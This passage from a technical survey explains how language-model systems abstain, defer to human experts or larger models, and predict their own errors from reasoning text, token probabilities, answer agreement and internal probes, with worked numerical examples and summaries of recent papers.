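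Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. The 9 missed claims out of 28 in the study by Rahali and colleagues are compatible with a true miss rate of about 18% to 51%. To show with 95% confidence that the share in the formula is below 2%, people would have to check 149 random cases and find no such error. With that many human labels, it may be simpler to calibrate on them directly, since the exact binomial test can certify a 5% limit on selective error with 105 accepted answers.

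A grader can also abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to calibrate a language model that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is low enough, which limits the error rate among its verdicts. *SCOPE* (2026) does the same for graders that choose the better of two answers. The answers a grader leaves ungraded are probably harder than the rest, so if the designer dropped them from the calibration set, the remaining cases would no longer be exchangeable with new ones. Counting them as wrong avoids this problem but lowers coverage.

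## Handing cases to a person or a stronger model

Chow's rule compares the model's chance of error with a fixed cost, which is enough when nobody takes over the case. Someone who does take it over can also be wrong, and more often on some cases than on others. Let a wrong answer cost 1, whoever gives it. The fee is the price of the alternative, such as a reviewer's time or a stronger model's computing cost. If the model answers, the average cost is its chance of error. If the system hands the case over, the average cost is the alternative's chance of error plus the fee. The cheaper choice is therefore:

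defer if (model's chance of error) − (alternative's chance of error) > fee

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule is optimal when there is no fee for deferring. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that it is also optimal when there is a fee.

Suppose an expert can answer the 1,000 questions in the four bands and errs on 4% of A, 5% of B, 16% of C and 80% of D:

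| Band | Questions | Model's error rate | Expert's error rate | Errors saved per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2% | 4% | −2 |
| B | 300 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| C | 200 | 36% | 16% | 20 |
| D | 100 | 90% | 80% | 10 |

If reviews were free, the system would keep band A and hand over everything else. It would give 135 wrong answers, compared with 200 for the model alone and 143 for the expert alone. With a fee of 0.08, band B would no longer be worth reviewing.

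If the expert has time for only 100 reviews, a threshold on the model's error signal sends all of D, where the model is least sure. That prevents 10 errors, while sending half of C would prevent 20. The best use of limited reviews is to start with the cases that gain most from them. This is equivalent to charging a fee for each review and setting it so that the cases still worth sending just fill the reviewers' time.

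Selective error is lower for the worse policy here. When the system defers D, 12.2% of the model's own answers are wrong, compared with 18.2% when it defers half of C. But residual risk also includes the expert's mistakes, and deferring D results in 190 wrong answers in total, compared with 180 for deferring half of C.

The rule therefore needs two error predictors, one for the model and one for the alternative. The expert's overall error rate is not enough. This expert gets 14.3% of all questions wrong, and a designer who assumed the same rate in band D would expect 100 reviews there to result in about 76 fewer errors.

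A system that can also abstain compares the penalties for a wrong answer, an abstention and a review. If these are 5, 1 and 0.1, the model should answer A, the expert should answer B and C, and the system should abstain on D, where the model and the expert are both usually wrong. The total penalty is 425, compared with 490 for the best rule that can only answer or abstain.

### Training a model to defer

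Madras and colleagues introduced the term "learning to defer". Their training objective adds the model's loss on the cases it keeps to the decision-maker's loss on the cases the model defers. The decision-maker is fixed, so training can only change the model and which cases it defers. If the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, the objective becomes the usual one for learning to abstain.

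One design puts two thresholds on the score of an existing yes-or-no model and defers the cases that score between them. Another trains a network whose decision to defer can also depend on the input itself. Using the input matters when the expert is good at one kind of doubtful case and bad at another. It also matters for fairness, because a model that is less biased than the expert should defer less often on groups the expert treats unfairly.

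The number of system errors is hard to minimize directly, because a small change in the network usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimize. Mozannar and Sontag proposed one that treats deferral as an extra class. With K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. For one training example, the loss is:

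loss = −log(share of the right answer) − e × log(share of deferral)

Here e is 1 if the expert answered this example correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for giving the right answer a larger share. The second rewards a larger share for deferral, but it is zero when the expert is wrong, so deferral then counts as one more wrong class. When the expert is right, the two terms compete because the shares must add up to 1.

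After training, the system defers if deferral has at least as large a share as the best answer. To see why this works, let q be the expert's chance of being right on a given input. The loss is then lowest on average when:

- the share of each answer = (probability that this answer is right) / (1 + q)
- the share of deferral = q / (1 + q)

The shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the model's chance of being right with the expert's. Suppose a question in band C has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, and q is 0.84. The ideal shares are 0.35 and 0.20 for the answers and 0.46 for deferral, so the system defers.

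Mozannar and Sontag also explain why training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help. In their example, the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and the data contain two groups. No line separates the classes in the larger group, but the expert classifies that group perfectly. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

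### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is Bayes-consistent, meaning that minimizing it over all possible functions, on the full distribution of cases, also minimizes the system's error rate. The proof doesn't cover a real network, which can represent only some functions and learns from a finite sample.

Realizable consistency takes the limits of the network into account. It requires that, if some network of the chosen kind makes no errors when combined with the expert, minimizing the surrogate over networks of that kind also finds an error-free system. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) report in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that the loss with deferral as an extra class lacks this property. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a loss that has it, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that this loss is also Bayes-consistent.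 Realizable consistency alone guarantees nothing when every available system makes some errors, which is the usual situation.

Some papers also prove how quickly the decisions improve as the surrogate loss falls. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, do this for a router, the component that chooses who handles a case, when all the experts are fixed. If no decision can cost more than 1, their bound is:

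excess cost of the decisions ≤ 2 × √(excess surrogate loss)

A surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum therefore guarantees only that the average cost is within 0.2 of the best possible. In the four-band example, the average cost is 0.200 for the model alone and 0.135 for the best deferral rule without a fee, so a router that meets this guarantee could still have a higher average cost than the model alone. Its actual average cost may be much lower than the bound.

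### Miscalibration and underfitting

Consistency also doesn't ensure that a trained network estimates the expert's accuracy, q, well. With the ideal shares, q equals the share of deferral divided by one minus that share. Deferral should therefore get a share of at most one half, even when the expert is perfect. A trained network can assign it more than that, which puts the estimate of the expert's accuracy above 100%.

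Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert for the CIFAR-10 photographs who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the others. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped the estimates at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was still 7.58 percentage points.

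Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class, plus one for whether the expert is right. The last output directly estimates the expert's accuracy and always lies between 0 and 1. This method reduced the average gap to 3.01 points, with similar or better system accuracy. Good estimates are especially useful when the fee changes, because the designer can subtract the new fee without retraining the network.

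Including a fee in the training loss can cause a different problem, underfitting, in which the classifier doesn't learn the task as well as it could. In the general version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option's weight is the highest cost among all options minus its own cost. With a fee of 0.1 and an example that the expert gets wrong, the right answer costs 0, a wrong answer 1 and deferral 1.1, so the weights are 1.1 for the right answer, 0.1 for each wrong one and 0 for deferral. With 100 classes, the 99 wrong answers have a combined weight of 9.9. If all training examples for some input looked like this, the ideal network would give the right answer a share of only 10%.

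The right answer still has the largest share, so the loss is consistent, but the network has to learn from a much smaller difference between that share and the others. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes this effect as a redundant form of label smoothing, a technique that spreads some of the weight over wrong classes. It reports that the flattening grows with the number of classes and makes the network more likely to confuse the best answer with a competing one. Researchers have proposed a correction after training and a loss that removes the extra weight.

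The usual extension to several experts adds one loss term for each expert who is right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that if six out of eight experts answer an example correctly, it gets seven times its normal weight. Training then concentrates on easy examples, where the choice between model and expert matters least. Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert avoids this, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts and can suppress a rare specialist. The paper's loss uses one softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. In its experiments, this was the only method that remained stable as the number of experts grew.

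### Leaving the model as it is

*Who Should Predict?* notes that joint training, which teaches the classifier to complement a person, may leave it making many errors on the cases likely to be deferred. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that this makes the system fragile, because the model has to answer those cases when staff are unavailable. *Who Should Predict?* adds a term that trains the classifier on every example, but this loses the realizable guarantee.

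Retraining is also expensive or impossible for many language models. In a two-stage method, the designer trains the model as usual, or takes an existing one, and then learns only the deferral rule. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) gives surrogate losses with consistency guarantees for this approach.

*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert and no fee, the second stage becomes an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem. If the model and the expert are both right or both wrong on an example, deferring doesn't change the number of errors, so training can leave that example out. On the remaining examples, only one of the two is right, and the classifier learns to predict which.

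For instance, the model gets 72 of the 200 questions in band C wrong and the expert gets 32 wrong. If they are both wrong on 20 questions, the expert corrects the model on 52 and is wrong on 12 that the model would have got right. If they are never wrong on the same question, the expert corrects 72 and is wrong on 32 that the model would have got right. Deferring saves a net 40 errors in both cases, so the overlap doesn't change the best decision. It does change the number of useful training examples, which are the questions that only one of them gets right. There are 64 with the overlap and 104 without it. All of these calculations need the expert's answers on labelled questions, including some that the system would not normally defer.

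### Cascades of models

Systems often defer to a larger model. In a cascade, a smaller model runs first and a deferral rule decides whether to run the larger one. The simplest rule defers when the first model's confidence is below a threshold. This rule uses no information about the second model, yet it often works well, and Jitkrittum and colleagues examined why.

They proved that confidence alone gives the best possible tradeoff if it ranks cases in the same order as the gain from deferring. This condition holds, for example, when the second model has the same error rate on every case. A general-purpose model that is better on all kinds of cases may come close to meeting it. The expert in the four-band example does not meet it, because the gain is larger in band C than in band D.

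The paper identified three situations in which confidence fails:

- **The second model is a specialist.** A low-confidence case may fall outside its specialty.
- **Some labels are random.** The first model has low confidence on these cases, but the second can't predict a random label either, so deferring them wastes computation.
- **The data change after training.** The two models may cope differently with the change.

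The experiments used image classifiers that are small by today's standards. In one, the first model was trained on all the ImageNet classes, and the second was trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the second model's training included all the other pictures, using its confidence too helped little. When it included only 4% or 2% of them, deferring based on the first model's confidence alone sent the second model many pictures it couldn't classify, and a rule that used both models' confidence was clearly better.

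A working cascade can't use the second model's confidence to decide whether to defer, because getting that confidence requires running the second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, how much deferring would help. It beat the confidence threshold in all three situations. However, with a specialist that had seen 8% of the other pictures, the gain from deferring was harder to predict, and one version of the network overfit its training data.

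Language models add the problem of measuring confidence in an answer with many tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities penalizes long answers. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.95 per token scores 0.36, while a 5-token answer with a probability of 0.85 per token scores 0.44. Averaging the probabilities can hide one doubtful token. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.93, even if the doubtful token is the name the question asked for.

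*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence scores for deciding when a small model should defer to a large one, using Google's FLAN-T5 models. Deferring based on the product of the token probabilities sent too many long answers to the large model, while using the average sent too many short ones. Quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the minimum, often worked better, but no single quantile was best for every task. A small learned rule that used several quantiles was the most consistent, and adding internal features from the small model and from the middle layers of the large one improved it further.

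More recent work trains the components of a cascade together. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) uses small classifiers that take as input the internal representations of answers from language models of increasing size. With more than two models, the decision at each stage has to account for later ones. Running the second model may be worthwhile even if it is no more accurate than the first, because its output can show whether the third is needed. The fees also add up, since a case that reaches the third model incurs the fees for all three.

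The paper proves Bayes consistency for its cascade loss. For a simpler router that picks one model at the start, it also proves that the excess cost is at most T × (K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss, with T models and K possible answers. Learning the router can take more labelled data than learning the classifiers, so the method then refines the simpler router with unlabelled cases. In the experiments, joint training was effective, and this refinement could correct routing errors when labels were scarce.

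### When reviewers have a backlog

Even with a fee per review, a system can send staff more cases than they can handle. Alves and colleagues prevent this by assigning cases in batches. One model estimates the classifier's chance of being right, another estimates each reviewer's, and a solver finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors within everyone's workload limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining. The reviewer model needs only one person's decision on each training case, not the whole team's. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

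Questions that arrive one at a time can form a queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system that receives a language model's answer and a confidence level and must either accept the answer or queue the question for an expert. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, a fee for each deferral, and a holding cost in every round for each waiting question. Experts always answer correctly in this model.

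The best rule is to defer when the expected cost of the model's error is higher than the full cost of deferring. The cost of deferring includes the fee and the expected increase in waiting costs, so it rises with the backlog. The system therefore defers answers whose chance of being right is below an accuracy threshold of 1 minus the ratio of the deferral cost to the cost of an error.

The paper's main experiments set the cost of an error to 1, the fee to 0.25 and the holding cost to 0.03 per round. The experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round, and the queue could hold eight questions. In the last round, when no new questions will arrive, these numbers give the following thresholds for the four bands:

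| Questions already waiting | Expected wait in rounds | Cost of deferring | System defers below this accuracy | Bands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% | C and D |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 61% | D |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.65 | 35% | D |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% | None |

In earlier rounds the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferred question can also delay later ones. With seven questions waiting, the system accepts even answers from band D, 90% of which are wrong. This minimizes the total cost, but users get less protection at busy times. A designer who has promised a fixed error limit can't let the threshold fall when the queue is long and would need to abstain on some questions instead.

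Assuming perfect experts also makes deferral look better than it may be. The expert from the first table saves at most 0.20 errors per review, which is less than the fee of 0.25, so the system should never defer to that expert, even when the queue is empty.

### Answers that nobody checks

The thresholds above require knowing how often the model is right at each confidence level. A system could learn this from the experts' verdicts while it runs, but it gets verdicts only on the questions it defers, a limitation called selective feedback. The verdicts also arrive late because deferred questions wait in the queue.

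Suppose a system should defer answers whose accuracy is below 69%, and answers at some confidence level are right 60% of the time. After five reviews, the system starts to rely on the observed accuracy. There is a 34% chance that at least four of the five answers were right, which gives an estimate of 80% or more. If that happens, the system accepts every answer at this level, receives no more verdicts on them and keeps the wrong estimate indefinitely. An estimate that is too low corrects itself, because the system goes on deferring answers and collecting verdicts.

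KL-PBD, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, avoids this trap by acting on a deliberately pessimistic estimate. It starts by assuming that the model is never right at any confidence level. In every round it does the following:

1. It adds the verdicts that have arrived and updates the observed accuracy at each level.
2. For each level, it computes a lower confidence bound, the lowest true accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the verdicts.
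3. It works out the best threshold for the current backlog as if these lower bounds were the true accuracies.
4. It defers the question if the lower bound for its confidence level is below the threshold.

The lower bound rises as reviews accumulate. In a run of 100,000 rounds, a level with 90 right answers in 100 reviews has a lower bound of about 68%, just under the highest threshold in the table. With 900 right in 1,000 reviews, the bound is about 84%. The algorithm therefore defers many good answers at first to find out that they are good. It does so less often when the queue is long, because the threshold is lower then.

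The paper measures performance by regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knows all the accuracies from the start. KL-PBD's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if each accuracy is either exactly on a threshold or not too close to one. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

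They tested the algorithm with two small Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence level. They used the correct answers in the datasets in place of expert verdicts.

On the two mathematics sets, agreement between the answers helped predict whether they were right. A rule that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 rounds. Agreement was a poor guide on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68% even when all 20 answers matched. On these questions, the simple rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD.

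KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, in some cases as little as a quarter of the original's. A version that used the observed accuracies without any pessimism fell into the selective-feedback trap. Algorithms that ignored the queue usually did much worse when reviews took time. The experiments drew questions repeatedly from a fixed dataset, so the accuracies never changed. If the model got worse at a level the system had already learned to accept, the system wouldn't detect the change because it would get no verdicts on those answers. This is a reason to audit some accepted answers at random.

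### Reviewers who change over the day

Reviewers' accuracy varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they called healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Per 1,000 healthy cases, false alarms rose from about 173 to 283.

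A change of this size can cancel the benefit of deferral. Suppose the expert's error rate in the four-band example rises by 11 percentage points in every band. A rule based on the old rates still defers B, C and D, and the system gives 201 wrong answers, one more than the model alone. Deferring only C would reduce the number to 182.

Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule information about time. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives the expert's most recent known result. Like the queue system, it gets feedback on whether the expert was right only for the cases it defers.

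The drifting experts in the main experiments are simulated. For CIFAR-10, the researchers measured how the accuracy of three real annotators changed during a session, then generated random right and wrong answers to match. The recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could not be distinguished from zero.

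Most of the improvement came from learning the usual course of a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's results reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, for example when the expert's accuracy dropped suddenly during testing. In a separate test on chest X-rays, the simulated expert followed the weekly pattern from a study of radiologists' fatigue, but the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare. Average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in that test, but the gain may be larger than a hospital would see because of the exaggerated drift.

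Simulated experts also leave out how people react to being handed a case. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the expert's accuracy depends only on how far into the session a case comes. Real fatigue may affect hard cases more than easy ones, and a deferral rule mostly sends hard ones. What the system shows people may also influence them. Verma and Nalisnick cite 2020 research in which AI systems misled even initially confident physicians into wrong diagnoses. If reviewers will see the model's answer, the designer should measure their error rate with that answer visible.

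A rule that tracks the reviewer's accuracy has its own risks. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and that the model takes over more cases exactly when human oversight is weakest. Also, once the system has mostly stopped deferring to a tired expert, it gets few new results from that person, so it may not detect that a break has restored their accuracy.

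## How well reasoning text predicts a wrong answer

A system can compute an error signal from the words of the reasoning text, from the probability of each token in it, or from the agreement between several reasoning texts generated for the same question. The model's internal activations are a fourth source, useful for comparison although they aren't part of the text.

| What the signal reads | Access it needs | Extra cost per question |
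|---|---|---|
| Words | The text, or a summary of it | Almost none for counting words; one or more model calls if another model judges the text |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Little, if the system saves them while the model writes |
| Agreement | Permission to ask repeatedly | Often 5 to 16 full answers |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | Little, after training a small classifier on labelled answers |

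### Hedges, checks and length

The exact ratio that Pandey and colleagues use is:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedging phrases / (checking phrases + 1)

A text with six hedges and two checks scores 2. Models express doubt in different words, so the method builds a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 unlabelled reasoning texts. The full method combines this score with the model's stated confidence, after putting both on a common scale.

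Across 21 pairings of a model with a multiple-choice benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.70 for the length of the text, 0.74 for semantic entropy, 0.75 for stated confidence, 0.75 for the ratio and 0.79 for the full method. A simpler combination of length and stated confidence reached 0.78, and its difference from the full method was not statistically significant.

The signal from hedging varies a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning contained no hedges on 53% of the questions, and 98.1% of those answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was free of hedges on only seven questions, and four of those answers were right. Both services return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so how each company summarizes it can affect the signal.

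Hedging also predicts errors in short explanations. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four language models label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer, and briefly explain each label. They trained a classifier on the words of these explanations to predict whether human coders agreed with the label. It classified 81% of 6,110 new labels correctly, with an F1 score of 0.83. The F1 score describes a single threshold, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC. About half of all the labels were wrong, compared with about 19% of those the classifier accepted.

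Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on hedging as explanations of right ones, which more often used words such as "because". But word counts are a crude measure of doubt. In one of the paper's examples of hedging, "might not be" describes a student's measurement rather than expressing doubt about the label.

Longer texts also have more room for hedges, so a count of hedges partly measures length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for this by comparing hedges per 1,000 characters and adjusting for text length. Wrong attempts at H-ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, still had denser hedging, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on a second set of tasks.

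Length can be a strong signal by itself. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.965 for length on one benchmark, although for a model without reasoning training. *U-Space* (2026) describes a test of how much a signal depends on length. The test keeps the question and answer fixed, fills the reasoning with increasingly long counting sequences, and confirms that the model would still give the same answer. If the signal rises or falls steadily, the added text must be the cause, because the answer's correctness hasn't changed.

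Wording predicts errors less well in some subjects. In *CoRA* (2026), many AUROCs for surface features of the text were between 0.50 and 0.60 on medical and science questions. On mathematics problems, the paper's training method raised the AUROC for one model from 0.592 to 0.741.

### Stated confidence after longer reasoning

Asking a model how confident it is takes little compute, but the answer may not be a useful signal of error unless the model reasons first. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%.

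Because the answers changed too, these two AUROCs are measured on different sets of errors. The comparison is cleaner on the factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed with about 220 tokens of reasoning (51% to 53%) but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers, used about as many tokens in total as the reasoned answers. Its AUROC over all the questions was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence, but only 37% of the short answers were right, compared with 55% of the reasoned ones. Even with a perfect signal, a system limited to 5% selective error could therefore answer at most 39% of the questions using the short answers and 58% using the reasoned ones.

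Podolak and Verma also gave the reasoning text alone to GPT-4o-mini, which tried to predict DeepSeek's final answer. The more uncertain this prediction was, the higher the error signal. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this signal had an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. They conclude that the text contains nearly all of the confidence signal. However, the rank correlation between the two signals was only 0.57, so they may detect partly different errors.

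### Reconstructing the question

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, look for cases in which a model has answered a different question from the one it received. Their method, trace inversion, has three steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning.
2. The model sees only this reasoning and reconstructs the question.
3. Three checks compare the two questions, and the system abstains if most of them find a mismatch.

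One check measures the similarity of the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The others use the language model itself and a separate safety model.

In one example, the original question described a grandson and grandfather booking a cab and asked who "was not comfortable using the phone". The reconstruction asked who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable. The original couldn't be answered from the description, and the altered wording suggests that the model treated it as a question about stereotypes. The two questions' embeddings were too similar to reveal the change, but the safety model detected it. The method could miss an arithmetic error, because such an error might leave the reconstructed question unchanged.

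Trace inversion beat five other methods in 33 of 36 pairings of a model with a dataset, measured by abstain accuracy, the share of cases in which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. This measure treats withholding a right answer as just as bad as giving a wrong one. For the four bands, accepting C as well as A and B raises abstain accuracy from 82.4% to 88%, but it also raises selective error from 5.4% to 12.2%. The results therefore don't show how much coverage trace inversion would allow under a strict error limit.

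### Token probabilities along the text

Grünefeld and colleagues measure uncertainty at every token in three ways:

- **Entropy** is higher when the probability is spread over more possible tokens.
- **p(1 − p)**, where p is the chosen token's probability, is highest when p is one half.
- **A gradient measure** estimates how much a small change in the model's weights would change p.

Applying each of the three measures to both the next token and the eventual answer gives six series of numbers. Five features summarize each series: its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the text, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A logistic regression uses these 30 features to predict whether the answer is right.

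On GSM8K, the AUROC of the logistic regression ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it was 0.799 for the largest model but close to chance for two others (0.519 and 0.550). Correct answers tended to follow a steeper and less even fall in uncertainty.

The best AUROC on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801. A system could therefore stop a doubtful attempt early, though 300 tokens may already cover much of the solution to a grade-school problem. A single type of uncertainty, such as entropy, reached an AUROC of up to 0.78, so a designer could skip the gradients, which require the model's weights and much more computation. The learned score in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) requires even less access to the model, because it uses only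 the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step.

A probability signal can also reverse direction when reasoning is turned on. Althoubi tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both modes, using the same weights, and found that a higher probability for the answer predicted that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on. A threshold chosen in one mode would therefore accept the answers more likely to be wrong in the other.

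### Agreement between several texts

Althoubi tested whether wrong answers vary enough for agreement to work as a signal by sampling eight answers per question and calculating the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question would match. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning raised this chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The chance rose for both models on all five benchmarks.

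Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were right, from 37% to 14%. An abstention policy therefore has fewer wrong answers to catch, but the remaining ones are more likely to agree with one another and pass the threshold. Althoubi cites results by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46, worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated every time.

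### Weighted voting with abstention

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, combine agreement with a judgment of each text:

1. The language model writes 16 reasoning texts, each ending in an answer.
2. A reward model, trained to rate the quality of responses, gives each text a score q.
3. Each text votes for its answer with a weight of e^q.
4. The system gives the answer with the most weight if its share of the total is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

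Suppose there are five texts. Three reach the answer 12, each with a score of 0, and two reach 15, each with a score of 1. A majority vote picks 12. The weighted vote gives 12 a total of 3 and 15 a total of 2 × 2.72 = 5.44, so it picks 15 with 64% of the weight.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold using 200 labelled questions. To keep marginal error at or below 10%, it allows at most 19 wrong answers among those questions.

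The best-known result is for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The system abstained on 4.9% of the problems and got 90.1% of the others right, while an ordinary majority vote over all problems was right 82.2% of the time. Abstention alone can't produce that improvement. Even if every abstention removed a wrong answer, accuracy would rise only to 82.2 / 95.1 = 86.4%. The rest has to come from changed answers, and the paper's results confirm this. Per 1,000 problems, they are approximately:

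| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1,000 | 822 | 178 | 82.2% |
| Weighted vote | 1,000 | 873 | 127 | 87.3% |
| Weighted vote with abstention | 951 | 857 | 94 | 90.1% |
| Majority vote with abstention | 840 | 753 | 87 | 89.6% |

Changing the answers accounts for about 5.1 of the 7.9 points, and abstaining for the other 2.8. The split is approximate because the figures come from different runs. In another of the paper's experiments, the weighted vote got 86.1% of all problems right, which would make the two contributions about equal.

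Abstention removed 33 wrong answers and 16 right ones. It raised accuracy because 98% of the right answers passed the threshold and only 74% of the wrong ones did. Gu and colleagues call this difference separability and prove that abstention can't improve accuracy at any threshold where the difference is zero.

The fairest comparison is with a majority vote that can also abstain. Under the same limit on marginal error, that vote had almost the same accuracy, 89.6%, but answered only 84% of the problems. The weights therefore helped mainly by increasing coverage, and gave about 104 more right answers per 1,000 problems.

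This was also the most favorable of the paper's ten pairings of a model with a dataset. In the other nine, with the same reward model and no abstention, weighting changed accuracy by −3.0 to +2.0 points. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same language model answered only 27% of the questions under a 5% limit on marginal error, and 17% of those answers were wrong.

Althoubi tested 280 combinations of a weighting method, a model and a dataset, and none improved on majority voting. The signals in that study came mostly from the model's own output. When Gu and colleagues used the language model's own token probabilities as weights in the GSM8K experiment, accuracy was 82.6%, barely higher than with a majority vote. The reward model seems to have helped because it added information from outside the language model.

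Generating the reasoning texts takes most of the computing time. In the GSM8K experiment, generating them for 1,300 problems took about two hours on one GPU, and scoring them took nine minutes. A smaller reward model gave similar results.

### Text compared with internal activations

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a model's activations at the last token of its reasoning to predict whether its answer was wrong. They trained a logistic regression probe on 100 competition mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five answers and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 when the model was right and 4.55 when it was wrong.

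A word-frequency classifier scored 0.59, but it used only the first step of the reasoning. A probe limited to the same step scored 0.787, so the fair comparison is a gap of about 0.20 instead of 0.36. A better model might also extract more from the text than word frequencies capture, as GPT-4o-mini did with DeepSeek's full reasoning.

Other models had less informative activations. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.852 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The paper also reports 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, using whichever layer did best on them. The same procedure gave 0.918 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, well above its 0.724 on new problems.

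Part of the probe's success may come from detecting hard questions. To check this, the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. Wrong answers had higher average probe scores in the four ordinary models, although the difference was small in one. The DeepSeek model showed no difference, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong answers.

Detecting hard questions is still useful for abstention, but it doesn't help with choosing between several answers to the same question. With 12 answers per problem, picking the one with the lowest probe score gave Qwen2.5-3B 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.

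### Misleading text on hard tasks

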